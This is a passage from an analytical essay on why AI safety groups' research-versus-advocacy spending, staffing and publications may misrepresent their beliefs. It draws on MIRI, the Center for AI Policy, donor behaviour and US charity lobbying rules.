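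*Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) used a more direct check. Several states require professional telemarketers to report how much they raise for each charity and how much they keep. The paper matched these reports from eight states to the charities' own Form 990s. Its main sample had 4,063 annual filings from 1,382 nonprofits, all of which had paid for fundraising. The nonprofit reported no fundraising expenses in 16 percent of the filings and appeared to report too little in another 20 percent.

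In their worked example, a nonprofit raises $100,000 itself and spends $60,000 on programs, $10,000 on administration and $20,000 on fundraising. A telemarketer raises another $25,000, keeps $18,750 and hands over $6,250, which the nonprofit spends on programs. If the nonprofit reports the telemarketer's fee as an expense, as the rules require, programs make up 58 percent of its spending. If it records only the $6,250 it received, programs make up 69 percent.

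Keating and colleagues blame inexperience more than deceit. The nonprofits that left out the fee were much smaller, with median assets of $255,000 against about $3.5 million for the others, and in the statistical model an audit raised the chance of correct reporting by 34 percentage points. Allen, Corradino and McAllister (2024), in *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting*, examine the more innocent possibility that a related organization is funding the nonprofit. In that case, a reported zero could be accurate for the nonprofit filing the form but still give a misleading picture of the work behind it.

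All of this research is about fundraising, so the error rates don't carry over to the split between research and advocacy. But many nonprofits misreport fundraising costs even though the IRS has explicit rules for them, and outside the narrow definition of lobbying, the form has no comparable rule for where research ends and advocacy begins. The reported split often depends on how a charity divides its employees' time, since pay is the largest expense at many nonprofits, according to the website Nonprofit Accounting Basics. The site describes one organization that reported zero fundraising costs even though it had a part-time employee who did nothing but fundraising and an executive director who helped.

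### Three researchers for every advocate

Counting people avoids some of these accounting problems. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a US advocacy group, estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He was confident that the true ratio, by his method, was between 3 and 4. He published the estimate in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts in which he urges funders to support more political advocacy.

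He classified people mostly by job title, using organizations' websites and LinkedIn. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. He divided managers according to what their staff did, and support staff according to the balance of work at their organization. He left out government employees, most professors and students, people who work on technical alignment, and groups devoted to recruitment or fundraising.

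Several of these choices affect the ratio. He omitted the 22 employees of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, to be conservative. Counting them as researchers would make the ratio 4.0. He also omitted CAIP's own staff of ten, because he expected them to lose their jobs for lack of funding. Counting all ten as advocates would make it 3.1. Including another 64 researchers at three organizations in Britain would raise it to 4.8, but he would then have to add British advocates as well.

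Counting staff by job title misses people who do both research and advocacy. Green-Lowe tries to correct for the advocacy that researchers do. If 200 researchers each spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, and are half as effective at it as professionals, they add the equivalent of ten advocates. The ratio of researchers to advocates then falls to roughly 180 to 65, or 2.8. He guessed both the tenth and the half. A tenth may be too low for MIRI, where governance researchers do much of the talking to officials.

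People with the same job title can do very different work, as his own scale of policy work shows. He ranks activities by how far they are from changing AI companies' incentives. Passing a law is level 0, lobbying for it is level 1, drafting a law or treaty is level 2, commenting on someone else's proposal is level 3, and general theory is level 4. His total counts policy analysts as researchers whether they draft bills or write about abstract principles, although he wants more people drafting bills and fewer writing about abstract principles. Work on MIRI's draft treaty would also count as research.

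The estimate helped his case, since he began the series with an appeal for donations to CAIP. He also kept his list of names and organizations private because some groups prefer to avoid attention, and offered to share it only case by case. Other people can therefore repeat the count but can't easily check his classifications. Still, the two groups would be equal only if he had misclassified 73 people as researchers, more than a third of the researchers he counted. Errors on that scale seem unlikely if "advocate" means someone whose main job is advocacy. The exact ratio is much less certain, since it would fall below 3 if ten of the researchers were really advocates.

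### Is AI 2027 research or advocacy?

Readers of the series disagreed about how to classify AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project about the arrival of superhuman AI, with one good ending and one bad. One reader cited it as evidence for the value of research, since most of the effort behind it had gone into research and many people had read it, including Vice President JD Vance. Another replied that the main text was an advocacy document, because the story pushed readers toward the ending in which the White House centralizes computing power and brings in outside oversight, while the supporting research was on a secondary page.

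The AI Futures Project instead called the scenario a best guess, informed by trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback, in a summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The critic in the comments acknowledged that the project denied recommending a slowdown, but thought the story worked as a pitch anyway because it was concrete enough for officials to imagine carrying it out. In the slowdown ending, for example, the president uses emergency powers to shut down the most advanced projects of five trailing AI companies and sell most of their computing power to the leading one, as *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* recounts.

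Both sides had a point, because they were measuring different things. AI 2027 was mostly research if measured by hours worked, but at least partly advocacy if measured by its likely effect on a reader in the White House. Anyone who counts staff as researchers or advocates has to choose one of these standards, and usually does so without saying which.

The project has since become more openly prescriptive. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Axios still described it as a research foundation, so an observer sorting organizations by type would count all its staff as research staff.

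### Leaders' time and publications

A hypothetical organization shows how far the measures can diverge. It employs four researchers and two campaigners at $120,000 each and spends $360,000 on advertising. Its accountant puts the director's salary under operations, although the director spends four days a week meeting officials and one reviewing research. In a year, the researchers publish eight papers and the campaigners two opinion articles.

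| Measure | Share that goes to advocacy |
|---|---|
| Dollars, without operations | 56% |
| Staff, without the director | 33% |
| Director's time | 80% |
| Publications | 20% |

Every figure is accurate. The dollar figure depends partly on prices. If advertising rates doubled and the organization bought the same number of advertisements, advocacy would rise to 67 percent of spending with no change in activity. The staff figure leaves out advertising and would also leave out volunteers. The director's calendar may show the organization's most important work, but it leaves out everyone else's, and outsiders rarely see it. Meetings with officials on the calendar can also mislead, because officials may simply insist on meeting the person in charge.

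Publications are the easiest to count because they are public, but counting them exaggerates the share of research for the same reason. A researcher who spends four weeks on a paper leaves a public record, while a colleague who spends that time in congressional offices may leave nothing an outsider can find. MIRI said several members of Congress had told it that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had a valuable impact on their thinking, but named none of them. One research project can also produce several publications. MIRI's governance team turned its draft treaty into a draft international agreement and then wrote a series of supplementary posts about it.

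Estimates of effort also depend on where the observer looks. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a post on LessWrong, expresses surprise that the forum, where many AI safety researchers publish, "still barely addresses governance and outreach", although it allows that the effort might be going on elsewhere. One commenter disputed the premise and guessed that about 15 percent of submissions were already on those subjects, which would put them among the most popular on the site. Even an exact count would be a poor measure of total effort, because a group that wants to persuade senators has little reason to post there.

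Publication counts can instead overstate public campaigning. An observer who gave each daily post on MIRI's AI StopWatch channel the same weight as a research paper would conclude that MIRI does almost nothing but outreach.

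## Staff skills, comparative advantage and what others already do

An observer who knows exactly how two groups spend their money can still misread their beliefs. One group might put all its money into verification research and the other all of its money into persuasion, even though they agree completely about which obstacle is worse.

### Two groups with one belief

Two groups, R and C, both value a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of adequate political will as much as a three-point increase in the chance of adequate verification. Both therefore think that will is the binding constraint. R employs engineers, and C employs organizers. With $1 million, R can raise the chance of adequate verification by 10 points or the chance of adequate will by 1 point, while C can raise them by 2 points or 4 points, respectively.

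| Group | Verification from $1 million | Will from $1 million | Value of that will, in units of verification | Best use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 1 | 3 | Verification research |
| C | 2 | 4 | 12 | Persuasion |

R should do verification research, since 10 is more than 3, and C should do persuasion, since 12 is more than 2. Someone who applied the simple rule would be right about C but would wrongly conclude that R considers verification the obstacle.

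Each group is following its comparative advantage, which means it does the activity that requires it to give up less of the other than its neighbor would. R would have to give up 10 units of verification to produce a unit of will, while C would give up only half a unit. R would choose verification whether it valued a unit of will at one unit of verification or at nine, so its budget shows only that it values a unit of will at less than 10 units of verification. C's budget shows only that it values a unit of will at more than half a unit of verification.

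It would be a mistake for R's staff to act on their belief by taking up campaigning. With $1 million each, the two groups now produce the equivalent of 22 units of verification, 10 from R and 12 from C. If both campaigned, the total would fall to 15.

R and C can each choose without considering what the other is doing. Real groups often can't, because the second person to do a job may add much less than the first. 80,000 Hours is a career-advice nonprofit in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do good using evidence and careful reasoning. Its article *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example. Carlie would have 2 units of impact in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would have 1 and 4. If outreach has room for both, both should do it. If their community needs only one person in each job, Carlie should do outreach and Dave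 research, for a total of 8 units instead of the 6 they would have if they swapped. Dave then does research even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is the better researcher. Anyone who inferred from his job what he thinks is important, or even what he thinks he is good at, would be wrong.

The answer changes again if Dave insists on doing outreach. Carlie would then add nothing as a second outreach worker, so she should do research, and her choice would reflect his stubbornness more than her own views.

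80,000 Hours faced a similar choice in its early days, when Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt were each considering whether to run the organization or take a well-paid job and donate to it. Todd became chief executive because he would be better at running it and Matt could earn more, though Todd might have done more good by earning money if he had been acting alone.

Separate organizations coordinate less easily than two colleagues, but some do coordinate. In its 2024 update on its mission and strategy, MIRI said it worked closely with groups whose legal structure left them freer to do advocacy. An organization with such partners can leave some of the persuasion to them without thinking that persuasion matters less.

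### A dissent inside MIRI

In the same update, Malo Bourgon wrote that policy and communications would probably rank above research in MIRI's priorities from then on. His colleague Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote. She agreed that MIRI could contribute in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but thought that in the medium to long term "research is our greater comparative advantage". She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more empirical researchers.

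Thiergart wanted MIRI to shift its technical work toward helping regulators, for example with safety standards and ways to regulate using metrics. She also wanted theoretical frameworks that drew on MIRI's experience in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed reasoners. She thought the field most lacked strong technical arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision makers in AI companies, and that MIRI could perhaps make a unique contribution there, more than with philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

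The disagreement was partly about what would work. Thiergart expected more from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulatory success within one to three years. But her point about comparative advantage doesn't depend on that forecast. A colleague who shared Bourgon's hopes for government action could have accepted her point and voted for a research-heavy budget. An outsider who saw MIRI spending mostly on research would then have wrongly concluded that it had little faith in politics. The outsider would also have misunderstood the purpose of the research, since Thiergart wanted much of it to persuade officials.

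### Skills outlast the beliefs behind them

Thiergart was appealing to abilities that MIRI had built over many years under earlier strategies. MIRI began to focus on agent foundations in 2013 and turned to more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Yet MIRI kept supporting both research programs on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022 while it looked for better plans, though the agent foundations team stayed the same size. MIRI shifted to policy and communications in 2023 and was still expanding its communications team when Bourgon announced the strategy. The makeup of MIRI's research staff in 2022 was therefore better evidence of what its leaders had believed in 2017 than of what they believed at the time.

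An organization's mix of staff can take years to reflect a new belief, even if the organization acts on that belief at once. Suppose an institute with 20 researchers decides that half its staff should be campaigners. If four researchers leave each year and the institute replaces each with a campaigner, it will take two and a half years to have ten of each. After one year, it will still have 16 researchers and only four campaigners, and an observer who counted them would attribute to the institute a belief it gave up a year earlier.

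The institute may also struggle to fill the posts. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* describes how hard it is to find specialists in areas such as policy who deeply share the effective altruism community's way of thinking. A newcomer can easily need several years to become fully informed and trusted. Applicants also choose organizations that already do the work they like. 80,000 Hours' impression is that skills in software engineering, mathematics and philosophy are relatively common in the community, and skills in the arts and humanities relatively uncommon. A research institute that recruits from this pool will probably get many more applications from analysts than from organizers, whatever its leaders now think about political will.

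Reputation changes slowly too. For most of its history, MIRI did alignment research and spoke to people who might do technical work themselves. That record helps it recruit mathematicians but presumably helps much less in persuading a senator's aide. In the two-factor model, the productivity figures a and b therefore partly reflect old decisions. An organization that hired researchers because it once thought research was the answer became good at research, so it now has a sound reason to continue even if it has changed its mind about the obstacle.

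### Neglectedness at the margin

What others already do matters as much as the skills of an organization's own staff. Neglectedness, or how little effort others put into an activity, affects marginal returns because people usually take the best opportunities first. For example, 80,000 Hours estimates that the first $10 million for AI alignment research does more than an increase from $100 million to $110 million.

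A group may therefore work on the lesser obstacle because many others already work on the greater one. Suppose again that a unit of will is worth three units of verification, and that output doubles only when spending quadruples. The first million dollars produces one unit of either. Other groups have spent $36 million on persuasion, which produced 6 units of will, and $1 million on verification, which produced 1 unit. A new group, equally good at both, has $1 million. Spending it on persuasion would add about 0.08 units of will, worth 0.25 units of verification, while spending it on verification research would add 0.41 units. The group should do verification research, and so should those that follow it, until total spending on verification reaches about $4 million. After that, the field should spend nine dollars on persuasion for each dollar on verification. Even if the new group's founders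 all think that will is the binding constraint, nobody could tell from their budget.

This reasoning also applies to a whole community. 80,000 Hours advises people who coordinate with others to ask which of the sufficiently good opportunities their community most neglects, rather than which is best in general. It roughly estimates how a community might divide its people even if everyone agreed on the priorities. About 40 percent would work in the most effective area and 23 percent in the next one or two. Another 12 percent would study which problems to prioritize, 15 percent would spread out over neglected areas that might become important, and 10 percent would go where success was likely. With this split, most people would work outside the area they all ranked first, though the figures could easily be off by ten points or more.

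In AI safety, advocacy may be more neglected than research. Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and identified 77 organizations for the research group Rethink Priorities. According to the executive summary of his report, which Rethink Priorities prepared, communication and policy advocacy focused on implementation are neglected. A donor could fund advocacy for this reason while believing that a lack of political will is no worse an obstacle than the one research addresses.

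### How campaigners make verification research more valuable

When others already work on persuasion, further persuasion becomes less productive. In the product model, where verification is useless without will, their work also makes verification research more valuable, even if further persuasion remains just as productive.

Suppose verification has a 60 percent chance of being adequate and political will has a 20 percent chance, which gives a 12 percent chance of a halt. Another percentage point of will adds 0.6 points to the chance of a halt, and another point of verification adds 0.2. This is one way to get the three-to-one value that R and C share. Now suppose campaigners elsewhere raise will to 30 percent. A point of will still adds 0.6 points, but a point of verification now adds 0.3 instead of 0.2.

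This can change what a third group should do. With $1 million, it can add 5 points of verification or 2 points of will. Before the campaign, verification research would have raised the chance of a halt by 1 point and persuasion by 1.2 points, so the group chose persuasion. After the campaign, research would raise it by 1.5 points and persuasion still by 1.2, so the group should switch to research. Its abilities haven't changed, and will is still the binding constraint, at 30 percent compared with 60 percent for verification. An observer might conclude that the group had lost faith in persuasion, when it was responding to other people's success at persuasion.

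80,000 Hours uses the same kind of formula for research and outreach, multiplying one by the other. Doubling either doubles the result, while increasing both by 50% makes it 2.25 times as large. A group that wants the largest result therefore has reason to welcome growth in the work it doesn't do.

The effect disappears if verification and will can't make up for each other. If the chance of a halt equals the smaller of the two, raising will from 20 to 30 percent adds no reason to improve verification, which is already at 60 percent. An observer who sees a group move toward verification after a successful campaign would therefore need to know how the group thinks the two combine before inferring anything about its beliefs.

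### The case that the field has too few advocates

For any of these reasons, an organization's allocation can differ from its beliefs without anyone making a mistake. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by Charbel Raphael, argues that the AI safety field is making a mistake. He claims that a lack of political will is the main constraint on AI safety, and that an additional unit of effort therefore does more good in advocacy than in research. He runs CeSIA, a think tank that does the kind of work he wants others to fund, and he advises readers to discount his argument accordingly.

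His evidence for the first claim is fairly strong. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums don't know that serious people consider AI a catastrophic risk. About 40 members of the US Congress, or 7 percent, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks). He counts roughly three who push for safety even when doing so hurts their own interests. He also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI governance and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one.

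A reader objected that the search missed submissions that used other words. With the help of an AI model, the reader found that 108 submissions, or 7 percent, raised loss of control or something similar. Charbel Raphael then used an AI model to review 64 flagged submissions and found about nine that mentioned extinction or a comparable outcome. More submissions raised these risks than the search had found, but few participants in the consultation stated the risk to humanity plainly.

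The second claim also needs evidence about marginal returns. He cites Green-Lowe's count of about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI governance and suggests that the ratio should be closer to one to one, or even three advocates for every researcher. He blames the imbalance on funding and status, since research carries prestige while work that changes a minister's mind is often invisible. One campaign group counted 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 were with civil society.

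None of this shows how much an additional advocate would achieve, and some of his evidence is discouraging. He cites a study of deep canvassing, in which ten-minute personal conversations on the doorstep shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff achieves almost nothing. In the product model, an organization that finds persuasion this hard should spend less on it, even if will is scarce.

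He answers that officials start to take a problem seriously after hearing about it several times from independent people, so a second or third group that visits the same ministry isn't redundant. If he is right, returns to persuasion rise before they fall, and the usual argument from neglectedness fails while they are rising. 80,000 Hours gives an example of rising returns in which two people should both do outreach, because together they achieve twice as much as they would if one of them did research. He also says that funders often overestimate how crowded advocacy is. Senior people have told him "that institution is already covered" when it turned out that one person had given one talk there in 2023.

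The post also addresses the objection that political will is going to rise anyway as AI becomes more alarming, and that verification will then be the bottleneck. Charbel Raphael replies that political will probably won't rise fast enough by itself and that basic verification mechanisms are good enough to start with. Harack and colleagues were less confident about the technology and thought states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centers. The two views are compatible if a first agreement covers something easier to check.

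### What AI safety leaders say they want

To show that the field's leaders agree with him, he cites a February 2026 survey of people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. The organizers published the answers of the 59 attendees who consented. One question asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and respondents could pick up to three of 14. Respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 percent.

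The contrast between leaders' apparent preference for more advocacy and the field's mostly research staff is weaker evidence than it seems that the field is ignoring its own beliefs. Green-Lowe's count leaves out technical alignment researchers, so the low ranking of technical research has little bearing on his ratio. Respondents who chose policy and governance may have wanted more governance research, and he would have counted the people who do it as researchers. His figures also date from 2025, and a field whose leaders changed their minds that year could not have replaced its staff by the following February.

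The question concerned additional resources, so the answers describe marginal returns. A leader who considers verification the greater obstacle could still pick advocacy because so few people do it. The leaders also don't decide how the field as a whole divides its effort. That depends on hundreds of separate decisions by donors, managers and job applicants, who may each sensibly base their choices on the skills available.

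The sample also has problems. One reader of the results complained that the organizers had invited people who already leaned toward certain views, and guessed that these views made up perhaps 30 percent of thinking in the field. The organizers replied that attendees held a wide range of opinions. In their summary of memos that attendees wrote for the meeting, they reported broad agreement that the field lacks talent more than money. If so, leaders may want more advocates but be unable to hire them.

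### Are researchers and advocates interchangeable?

A professional policy advocate who broadly agreed with *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* warned against treating all research as a rival to advocacy. In corporate lobbying, the advocate had relied on extensive audience data, because some messages do nothing and others put people off. The advocate cited a Social Change Lab experiment that tested how 11 possible harms from AI affected the willingness of about 3,500 participants to act. Job loss was the harm people mentioned first, but it was among the least effective at getting them to act. Reading about AI-enabled warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did.

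In the post, Charbel Raphael had already called for this kind of research. It would make each hour of advocacy more effective, but the people doing it would be counted as researchers in a headcount. If a campaign group hired three of them to test its messages, the field would appear to have moved away from advocacy. Another commenter, who urged readers to call their representatives in Congress, feared that people would use message research as an excuse not to talk to anyone.

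A more skeptical reader doubted that today's best AI safety practices would be enough even if companies and governments adopted them, but still thought that a fair number of researchers below the top tier should move toward advocacy if they had the opportunity and a minimum of skill. This is an argument from comparative advantage, since an outstanding researcher who becomes an average lobbyist gives up much more valuable research than a mediocre one does.

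Charbel Raphael replied that the bar for advocacy is lower than people assume. He has seen many people with technical backgrounds do it well, especially alongside colleagues who know the institutions. He also points to Samuel Buteau, who ran ControlAI's campaign in the Canadian Parliament by himself. Buteau persuaded a cross-party group of members to sign a public statement and prompted a series of hearings on superintelligence. But Charbel Raphael wants more people to move into advocacy, and he cites only successes, which don't show how many researchers would fail at it.

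Whether researchers can move into advocacy may depend on what kind of research they do. A reader of Green-Lowe's series argued that very few people can both do AI research and campaign for AI governance, so the field should fund both and not expect people to switch between them. Green-Lowe replied that he had no complaint about technical research and was comparing advocacy with governance research, and the reader then agreed with him. Someone who already drafts bills and briefs officials has much less to learn about lobbying than someone who designs tamper-proof hardware. Verification research needs both kinds of people, so an organization that wanted to move its verification team into advocacy might find that half of them could switch.

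## Donors and nonprofit law

An organization with the right staff for advocacy still needs donors who will pay for that work and a legal form that allows it. Either requirement can make its split between research and advocacy differ from the one its leaders think is best.

### Restricted grants and matching offers

A donor can influence an allocation most directly through a restricted grant, which the organization may spend only on a purpose the donor names. Spending on that purpose can rise by less than the full grant, because the organization can move its other money. In the product model, the organization with $6 million spent $2 million on verification and $4 million on advocacy. Suppose a foundation gives it another $1 million for verification research only. The best split of $7 million is $2.5 million for verification and $4.5 million for advocacy. To get there, the organization spends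 the whole grant on verification and moves $0.5 million of its own money from verification to advocacy, so spending on verification rises by only half the grant.

The restriction matters once the grant exceeds what the organization would have spent on verification anyway. An organization with $2 million of its own and a $6 million verification grant might prefer to spend $3 million on verification and $5 million on advocacy. The grant requires it to spend at least $6 million on verification, so an observer sees 75 percent of the budget going to research. That figure reflects the foundation's wishes, and it shows only that the organization accepted the grant and chose not to add its own money to the research.

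In a matching offer, one donor promises to add to what others give, which lowers the price of whatever the match covers. If a foundation doubles every gift for verification research but none for advocacy, other donors can fund twice as much research with each dollar. Some will choose research even though they think advocacy does somewhat more good per dollar spent. An offer to match all gifts to an organization affects the size of its budget but lets its leaders decide how to split the money between research and advocacy.

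### Groups that bend and groups that survive

Donors can affect allocations without attaching conditions. An organization may plan its work around what it expects donors to like, or donors may pick organizations that already do what they favor.

In a hypothetical field of 20 groups with equal budgets, ten spend 80 percent of their money on research and ten spend 20 percent, so research gets half the total. Funders then renew their support for nine of the research-heavy groups but only four of the others, and the rest close. Research now gets 62 percent of the money, although no group has changed its budget split or its views. In a second field that starts out the same, every group raises its research share by 12 percentage points to please funders, so all 20 survive and research also gets 62 percent.

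If funders only determined which groups survived, a surviving group's budget is no less reliable as a guide to its beliefs. But if groups shifted their spending toward research to satisfy funders, their budgets overstate their faith in research. Someone studying a single group therefore needs to know which happened, and can find out by following individual groups for several years and keeping track of those that closed.

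According to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety. Besides assessing proposals, they headhunt founders, design funding programs and advise grantees on strategy. A grantmaker who recruits a founder influences the split between research and advocacy before the organization has a budget. One who gives persuasive advice may change what the leaders believe, and the budget then reflects a view they sincerely hold but got from the grantmaker. If ten groups all favor research, their agreement may therefore reflect one grantmaker's opinion rather than ten independent judgments.

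### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), Jason Green-Lowe's advocacy group, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It had promoted a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent audits and emergency powers for the government. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers and got their edits into three draft bills. They also endorsed about a dozen bills.

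One former employee blamed CAIP's own mistakes as well as its funders. CAIP had hired too quickly, which left some people in jobs that didn't suit them and the organization short of technical expertise. The staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The employee at first assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funding world, some of whom mainly blamed CAIP's shortcomings, the employee gave more weight to those mistakes and concluded that funders were willing to support advocacy but set the bar too high.

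In forum comments, Green-Lowe put more of the blame on funders. He thought they relied far too heavily on a co-founder's loss of interest, which was mostly for private reasons. Donors eventually told him that other organizations were more cost-effective, but they didn't say which effects they meant or how they measured them. He said he would probably have accepted the decision if a funder had told him whom CAIP had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic.

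*An Activist View of AI Governance* suggests that funders neglect advocacy because most of them come from academic research. The paper reviews public biographies of staff at five large AI safety funders and finds the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 political experts, counting people with partial political experience as fractions of an expert. The imbalance fits this explanation, but it could also have arisen because funders had good reasons to support research and hired people able to judge it. The criticism may also have been going out of date as it was made, because one of the five, Open Philanthropy, hired a governance expert in April 2025, and another, Longview Philanthropy, was advertising for an AI policy expert that June.

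The funders have said less in public, but the former employee reported two of their worries: a clumsy group might use up the limited time officials have for AI safety, and advocacy can do lasting damage if it makes the issue partisan or leads to a bad law. Failed research usually just wastes money. A funder with these worries could believe that political will is the binding constraint and still turn down most advocacy proposals, so a funder's grants are no safer a guide to its beliefs than an organization's budget is to the organization's.

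Funders paid for some advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supported CAIP and several similar groups, and Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to another, Americans for Responsible Innovation. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* credits philanthropy with supporting both research, such as AI 2027, and the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI regulations. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, helped fund CAIP. His support is some evidence against the suspicion, held by some forum readers, that investments in AI companies made funders reluctant to slow AI down.

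Spending on direct advocacy still looks small. The former employee guessed that it received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, or 2.5 percent. The true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent, since funders don't report every grant. The $800 million includes technical research, so advocacy's low share doesn't by itself show that governance funders preferred papers to lobbying.

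Whatever the reasons for it, CAIP's closure is a case of selection, because CAIP remained an advocacy group until its money ran out. Removing its ten staff from Green-Lowe's count raises the ratio from 3.1 to 3.6 researchers per advocate. The field therefore moved toward research even if nobody in it had become more optimistic about research.

### What MIRI's donors do and do not show

MIRI's fundraising went better. In December 2025, its first fundraiser in six years raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, and SFF provided the $1.6 million in matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI was still well short of its $6 million target until January, when an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete it. Shortly afterward, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

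These gifts total $16.3 million, about two years of spending at the level MIRI had projected for 2026. Moskovitz gave 61 percent of the total. MIRI probably did not turn to advocacy to please such donors, because it changed its strategy in 2023 and published its 2026 budget before the two large gifts arrived. When it changed course, it had not held a fundraiser since 2019 and was under little pressure to find new donors. In a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, Roko wrote that MIRI had 11 people on the payroll and about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022.

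These donors seem more likely to have chosen MIRI because of what it was already doing, or in spite of it. MIRI estimated that 195 of the fundraiser's donors were new and 155 had given before. The returning donors provided 62 percent of the money, although MIRI had changed its strategy significantly since its last appeal. Some may have agreed with the change, while others may have trusted MIRI regardless. A gift to the whole organization doesn't show which part of its work the donor wanted to support.

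The same is true of the $10 million. Moskovitz's fortune is also the main source of the money Open Philanthropy advises on, and Open Philanthropy had declined to fund CAIP. If he shared a general bias against advocacy, it is odd that he gave so much to MIRI, which planned to spend more on outreach than on research. But he may have given the money for the research, or thought that MIRI was a better organization than CAIP.

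MIRI mentioned no conditions when it announced the gifts. Even a donor who sets no conditions can influence later budgets, because leaders who hope for another $10 million have a reason to consider the donor's preferences. In the short run, though, the gifts probably make MIRI more independent, because they roughly tripled its reserves and it had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money.

MIRI's income also depends on cryptocurrency prices. It has often received substantial support from crypto-linked donors in boom years, and it suggested that a market fall in late 2025 may have reduced their giving. Since the size of a budget can affect how an organization divides it between research and advocacy, a rise in the price of bitcoin could change MIRI's allocation even if its beliefs and its donors' preferences stayed the same.

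### How much a charity may lobby

By default, a 501(c)(3) organization such as MIRI may not make attempts to influence legislation a "substantial part" of its activities. The IRS decides what is substantial from all the facts and circumstances, including the money spent and the time of employees and volunteers. According to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Under the Insubstantial Part Test* (2021), the IRS has never given absolute guidance on how much lobbying is substantial. Charities can look to a 1950s federal court decision that used a figure of 5 percent of an organization's "time and effort".

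A charity that lobbies too much in a single year may lose its tax exemption and owe a tax of 5 percent of its lobbying spending. Managers who approved the spending, knowing it would probably end the exemption, may owe another 5 percent. A cautious director who is unsure of the limit has good reason to stay well below it.

Congress was concerned about this test and created an alternative in 1976, as Tax Notes explains. Under section 501(h) of the tax code, a charity can choose to be held to a dollar limit by filing a form, which is one page long according to Political Law Briefing (2026). The limit is set by a schedule in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* and depends on the charity's exempt-purpose spending. This is broadly what the charity spends on its mission, including lobbying and a share of administration but not the cost of a separate fundraising department.

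| Exempt-purpose spending | Most the charity can spend on lobbying without paying tax |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of it |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount above $1.5 million |
| More than $17 million | $1 million |

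A charity with $8 million of exempt-purpose spending, roughly MIRI's total projected spending for 2026, may spend up to $550,000 on lobbying, or about 7 percent of the $8 million. That ceiling is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million of spending plus 5 percent of the remaining $6.5 million, which is $325,000. No more than a quarter of the ceiling, $137,500, may go to grassroots lobbying.

A charity can exceed the limit, but it owes a 25 percent tax on the excess. If this one spent $750,000 on direct lobbying, it would owe $50,000 on the extra $200,000. According to the IRS, it would lose its exemption only if its lobbying over four years averaged more than 150 percent of the limit. With a constant budget, that means an average of more than $825,000 a year.

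The schedule also lowers the share of its spending that a charity may put into lobbying as it grows. A charity that spends $500,000 may use 20 percent of it for lobbying, but one that spends $40 million may use only 2.5 percent. An observer comparing the two might conclude that the larger one had less faith in lobbying, even though both were at their legal limits.

### What counts as lobbying, and when a treaty does

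The limits apply to lobbying, which doesn't include nonpartisan research or general warnings about AI, so a charity under the 501(h) schedule can spend as much as it likes on those. The limits would restrict advocacy much more if they covered all of it.

A single added sentence can turn research into grassroots lobbying. The federal regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) gives the example of a balanced study of a pesticide that supports a bill to ban it and names undecided senators on the relevant committee. The study still counts as research, but it becomes grassroots lobbying if the organization adds a line telling readers to write to those senators.

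Later events can also turn research into lobbying. In another example, an organization sends a one-sided report on specific legislation to 50 people. Two months later, it mails the report to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to write to their senators. The cost of the letter counts as grassroots lobbying, and so does any cost of preparing the report that the organization paid in the six months before the mailing. A verification paper that argued for a bill could likewise become lobbying months after it was written.

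The default test, which applies to charities that have not chosen the 501(h) schedule, is stricter. Under it, the IRS generally treats advocating the adoption or rejection of legislation as lobbying, even without a call to action. The same published praise of a bill could therefore count as lobbying for one charity but not for another. The default test also counts volunteers' time. Under the 501(h) schedule, a charity whose unpaid volunteers collect signatures for a bill door to door counts only its own costs, such as recruiting and training them and printing the petitions.

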